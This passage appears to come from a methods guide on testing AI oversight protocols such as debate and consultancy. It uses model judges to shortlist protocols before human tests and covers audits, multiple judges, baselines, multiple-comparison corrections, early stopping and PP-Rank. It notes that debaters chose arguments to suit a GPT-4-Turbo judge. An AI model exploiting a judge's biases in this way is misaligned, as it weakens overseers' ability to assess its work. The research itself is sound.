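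Nobody knows r well for oversight protocols. The five arrangements that Carro and colleagues tested with people and with Claude give an r of 0.84, but with only five points the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.99. The assumption of normality is also doubtful when the list contains many near-copies of one protocol, or one protocol that works quite differently from the rest.

### Good protocols that the screen rejects

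A useless protocol on the shortlist does limited harm. If it has no effect on people, a 5% two-sided test will wrongly show a benefit 2.5% of the time, and the main loss is a few hundred human judgements. Dropping a good protocol can do much more harm. Under the same assumptions as in the table, the protocol that is truly best for people misses the model's top four 18% of the time when r is 0.8, 45% of the time when it is 0.5 and 68% of the time when it is 0.2. A longer shortlist and a lenient rule are therefore better. A strict rule can do serious harm. In Carro and colleagues' study, for example, a screen with Claude that kept only protocols better than direct answering would have dropped debate.

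The most direct safeguard is to test a random sample of the rejected protocols with people. Suppose the team tests four of the 16. If three of the 16 would beat the shortlist's winner, the sample has a 61% chance of including at least one of them, but if only one would, the chance is 25%. Finding no better protocol in the sample is weak evidence that there are none. Even if seven of the 16 were better than the winner, a random four would miss all of them 7% of the time.

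An audit of this size doubles the number of protocols that people must judge. The team could instead give each audited protocol a quarter of the usual number of judgements. Those are too few to assess any one protocol, but pooling them shows how well rejected protocols work on average. This indicates whether the screen separates good protocols from bad ones. Including the audited protocols also gives a better estimate of r than using the shortlist alone, where all the model scores are high.

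An audit of rejected protocols represents the rest of them only if the audited ones are chosen at random. Khan and colleagues did something similar to an audit when they collected 519 human judgements on debates and consultancies by two systems with lower tournament ratings. But they picked those systems because of their low ratings, so the results are a poor guide to debaters with intermediate ratings.

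### Using several judge models

Another safeguard is to screen with several judge models. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo all ranked the same three debaters highest, but each ranked a different debater fourth. The choice of judge would therefore have changed a shortlist of four but not a shortlist of three.

Part of that disagreement probably came from how the debaters chose their arguments. Many of them generated several drafts and used GPT-4-Turbo to pick the most persuasive, which suited their arguments to GPT-4-Turbo as a judge. A team that tunes its protocols against one model should include a different model in the screen.

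In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models judge whether answers to 600 difficult questions were correct, given the true answers. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average, but they made different kinds of mistakes. The share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer varied by up to 56.1 percentage points between models, and a more detailed prompt reduced it by 28.9 points. Most of the answer key came from the judges' own near-unanimous verdicts, so the study may miss errors that all the models share.

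A judge that accepts too many wrong answers will undervalue any protocol that works by exposing them. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that model judges recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. A majority vote doesn't correct a fault that most judges share, so they let a minority of judges veto an output. A team could adapt this to screening by keeping any protocol that one of its judge models ranks highly, even if the others don't. The study concerned single outputs, so it doesn't establish that the rule would work for protocols.

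Averaging the scores of several judges helps less than it may seem to. If each of m judge models has a correlation r with human effects and the judges correlate with one another at c, their average has a correlation of

r × √(m / [1 + (m − 1) × c])

With an r of 0.5 and a c of 0.6, three judges reach 0.58, and adding more similar judges cannot raise this above 0.65. The extra model judgements cost little, and most of the expense comes from keeping every protocol that any judge rates highly, because each one needs its own human sample.

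### Keeping a baseline

The human test also needs a baseline, such as direct answering or consultancy, even if the model judges scored it poorly. Without one, the team could compare the shortlisted protocols with each other but couldn't tell whether any of them helps. The team can't take the baseline from an older study, because the judges and questions would differ.

Since every protocol is compared with the same baseline, it is more efficient to collect more judgements for the baseline than for any single protocol. With four protocols, the most efficient split has twice as many for the baseline. For a total of 1,200 judgements, that means 400 for the baseline and 200 for each protocol, which makes the variance of each estimated protocol effect 10% smaller than an equal split would.

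When there are only a few variants, a team can skip the shortlist and collect human data on all of them. Divekar ranked three versions of a search system by using PPI to combine 100 human labels with 8,400 model judgements. Estimates from the model's judgements alone were too high for all three versions, and only the corrected estimates distinguished between them. A live test with customers confirmed the ranking, with about 4% more daily sales for the winner. This approach wouldn't work for 20 debate protocols, because with ten human judgements each, the standard error for a protocol that is 80% accurate would be nearly 13 percentage points.

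### Testing several protocols at once

If a team compares four protocols with a baseline and none of them works, it has up to a 19% chance of finding at least one significant difference at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 1.25% here. To detect a difference between 88% and 78% with the usual 80% power, the team would then need about 310 judgements per protocol instead of 218.

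The correction for multiple comparisons only has to cover the four protocols in the human test, not the other 16, because the human judgements were made on new questions and played no part in choosing the shortlist. If the team had tested all 20 with people and reported the best, it would have needed about 415 judgements per protocol. Screening therefore reduces both the number of human tests and the number of judgements each one needs.

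Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 1.25%, the next with 1.67% (5% divided by 3) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Arawjo warns that the Bonferroni correction can be too strict when comparisons share items, because their results tend to rise and fall together. The evalstats software instead widens all the confidence intervals just enough to hold jointly, and puts protocols it can't distinguish in the same band.

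The team can also use the model's ranking to avoid correcting for multiple tests. To do this, it commits to testing the protocols in order of their model scores, each at the full 5% significance level, and stopping at the first one that fails. But if the top-ranked protocol fails its test with human judges, the team can't claim anything about the other three.

### Stopping early

Human judgements arrive over weeks, and a team may want to stop as soon as the result is clear. If it checks the data five times at equal intervals and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, its false-positive rate is about 14%.

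Medical researchers solve this by setting stricter thresholds for early checks. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule with five checks, the team would stop at the first only if p were below about 0.000005, while the threshold at the last would be about 0.041. The study could need up to about 3% more judgements than one without early checks, but if the effect is as large as the team planned for, it uses nearly a fifth fewer on average. A study that stops early tends to overestimate the effect, though, because it stops when the data look unusually good.

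Some methods require the team to plan beforehand when it will check the results. Others remain valid however often the team checks, including one by Gu and colleagues for ranking language models from human comparisons, but they generally need more data for the same precision.

### Letting human results decide what to test next

A team can also use early human results to decide which protocols deserve more judgements. This adaptive sampling saves people's time on clearly poor protocols, but it biases ordinary averages. Suppose a protocol has a true human accuracy of 80%. The team collects 20 judgements, drops the protocol if fewer than 15 are correct, and otherwise collects 20 more. Its reported accuracy will average 78.7%, because an unluckily low first result is reported unchanged if the protocol is dropped, while a luckily high one is averaged with 20 more judgements.

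*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces PP-Rank, a method that corrects for this and also uses a model judge. It is meant for websites where people compare answers from two AI systems and the site chooses which pair to show next. The site records the probability with which it chose each pair. PP-Rank weights each human verdict by the inverse of that probability, as a team using PPI would if its items had unequal chances of selection.

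PP-Rank uses the model judge as PPI++ does, except that it can give the judge a different weight for each pair. It then calculates confidence intervals for all the differences in strength at once and turns them into a range of possible ranks for each system. If the worst rank in a system's range is fourth, the site can certify that the system is in the top four.

Sargent and colleagues tested this on ten language models. They used 10,000 comparisons per trial and model judgements on another 30,000 prompts, and a separate AI model simulated the human preferences. When the site picked pairs evenly and used only the simulated human verdicts, it correctly certified the best system in 38% of trials. Concentrating comparisons on systems that might still be the best raised this to 52%, and adding the model judge through PP-Rank raised it to 74%.

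Methods that ignored the adaptive sampling produced very unreliable intervals. In trials where sampling favoured the leading systems, the intervals were meant to contain the true difference 90% of the time. For the worst-covered pair, they did so 40% of the time with unweighted human data and 0% with standard PPI++, compared with 88% for PP-Rank.

The theory also covers average ratings, so a team could probably adapt the method to judges' accuracy under different protocols. But with 10,000 comparisons, more than ten times the size of Khan and colleagues' final human test, PP-Rank put all ten systems in the right order in only 36% of trials. Its guarantees hold for large samples and for an end date fixed in advance, so a team can't rely on them if it stops whenever the ranking looks clear.

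PP-Rank also requires every pair to keep some chance of being selected. Sargent and colleagues prove that if that chance shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimator can measure the pair's result with the usual precision, even with a good model judge. The only exception they describe is a judge that reproduces every human verdict exactly. The extreme case is a protocol that people never see, so an adaptive study needs something like a permanent random audit of every protocol.

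A simpler form of adaptation is to plan unequal sample sizes from the start. Kim recommends collecting more human ratings for types of item that the model predicts poorly. A team could likewise collect more human judgements on protocols that its judge models disagree about. Ordinary averages remain valid because the team sets the sample sizes before any human results arrive.

### Protocols that nobody judged

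For a protocol that no person judged, a team can report which model acted as judge, how accurate it was, and that the protocol wasn't shortlisted. The team can't say that the protocol fails with people, or that the shortlist's winner is the best of the 20.

Even if a team knows r, it can infer little about the human effect of any one rejected protocol, and it can infer even less if it doesn't know r. Suppose r is 0.5, human effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the protocol's model effect is one standard deviation below average. Its expected human effect is 2 points below average, but the 95% range runs from about 9 points below to 5 points above.

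A random audit supports a claim about the rejected protocols as a group. If people judge four of the 16, with 218 judgements each, and are right 71% of the time, the team can estimate that average human accuracy across all 16 is 71%. With a standard deviation of 4 points between protocols, the standard error would be about 2.3 points. The team could then say that the rejected protocols did worse on average than the shortlisted ones, but still couldn't say that any particular untested protocol doesn't work.

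The same restriction applies to small changes in a tested protocol. Kenton and colleagues found that changes such as the number of rounds rarely affected their model judges' results. If people have judged only three-round debates, that finding is a reason to expect similar results with four rounds, but four-round debates remain untested with human judges.
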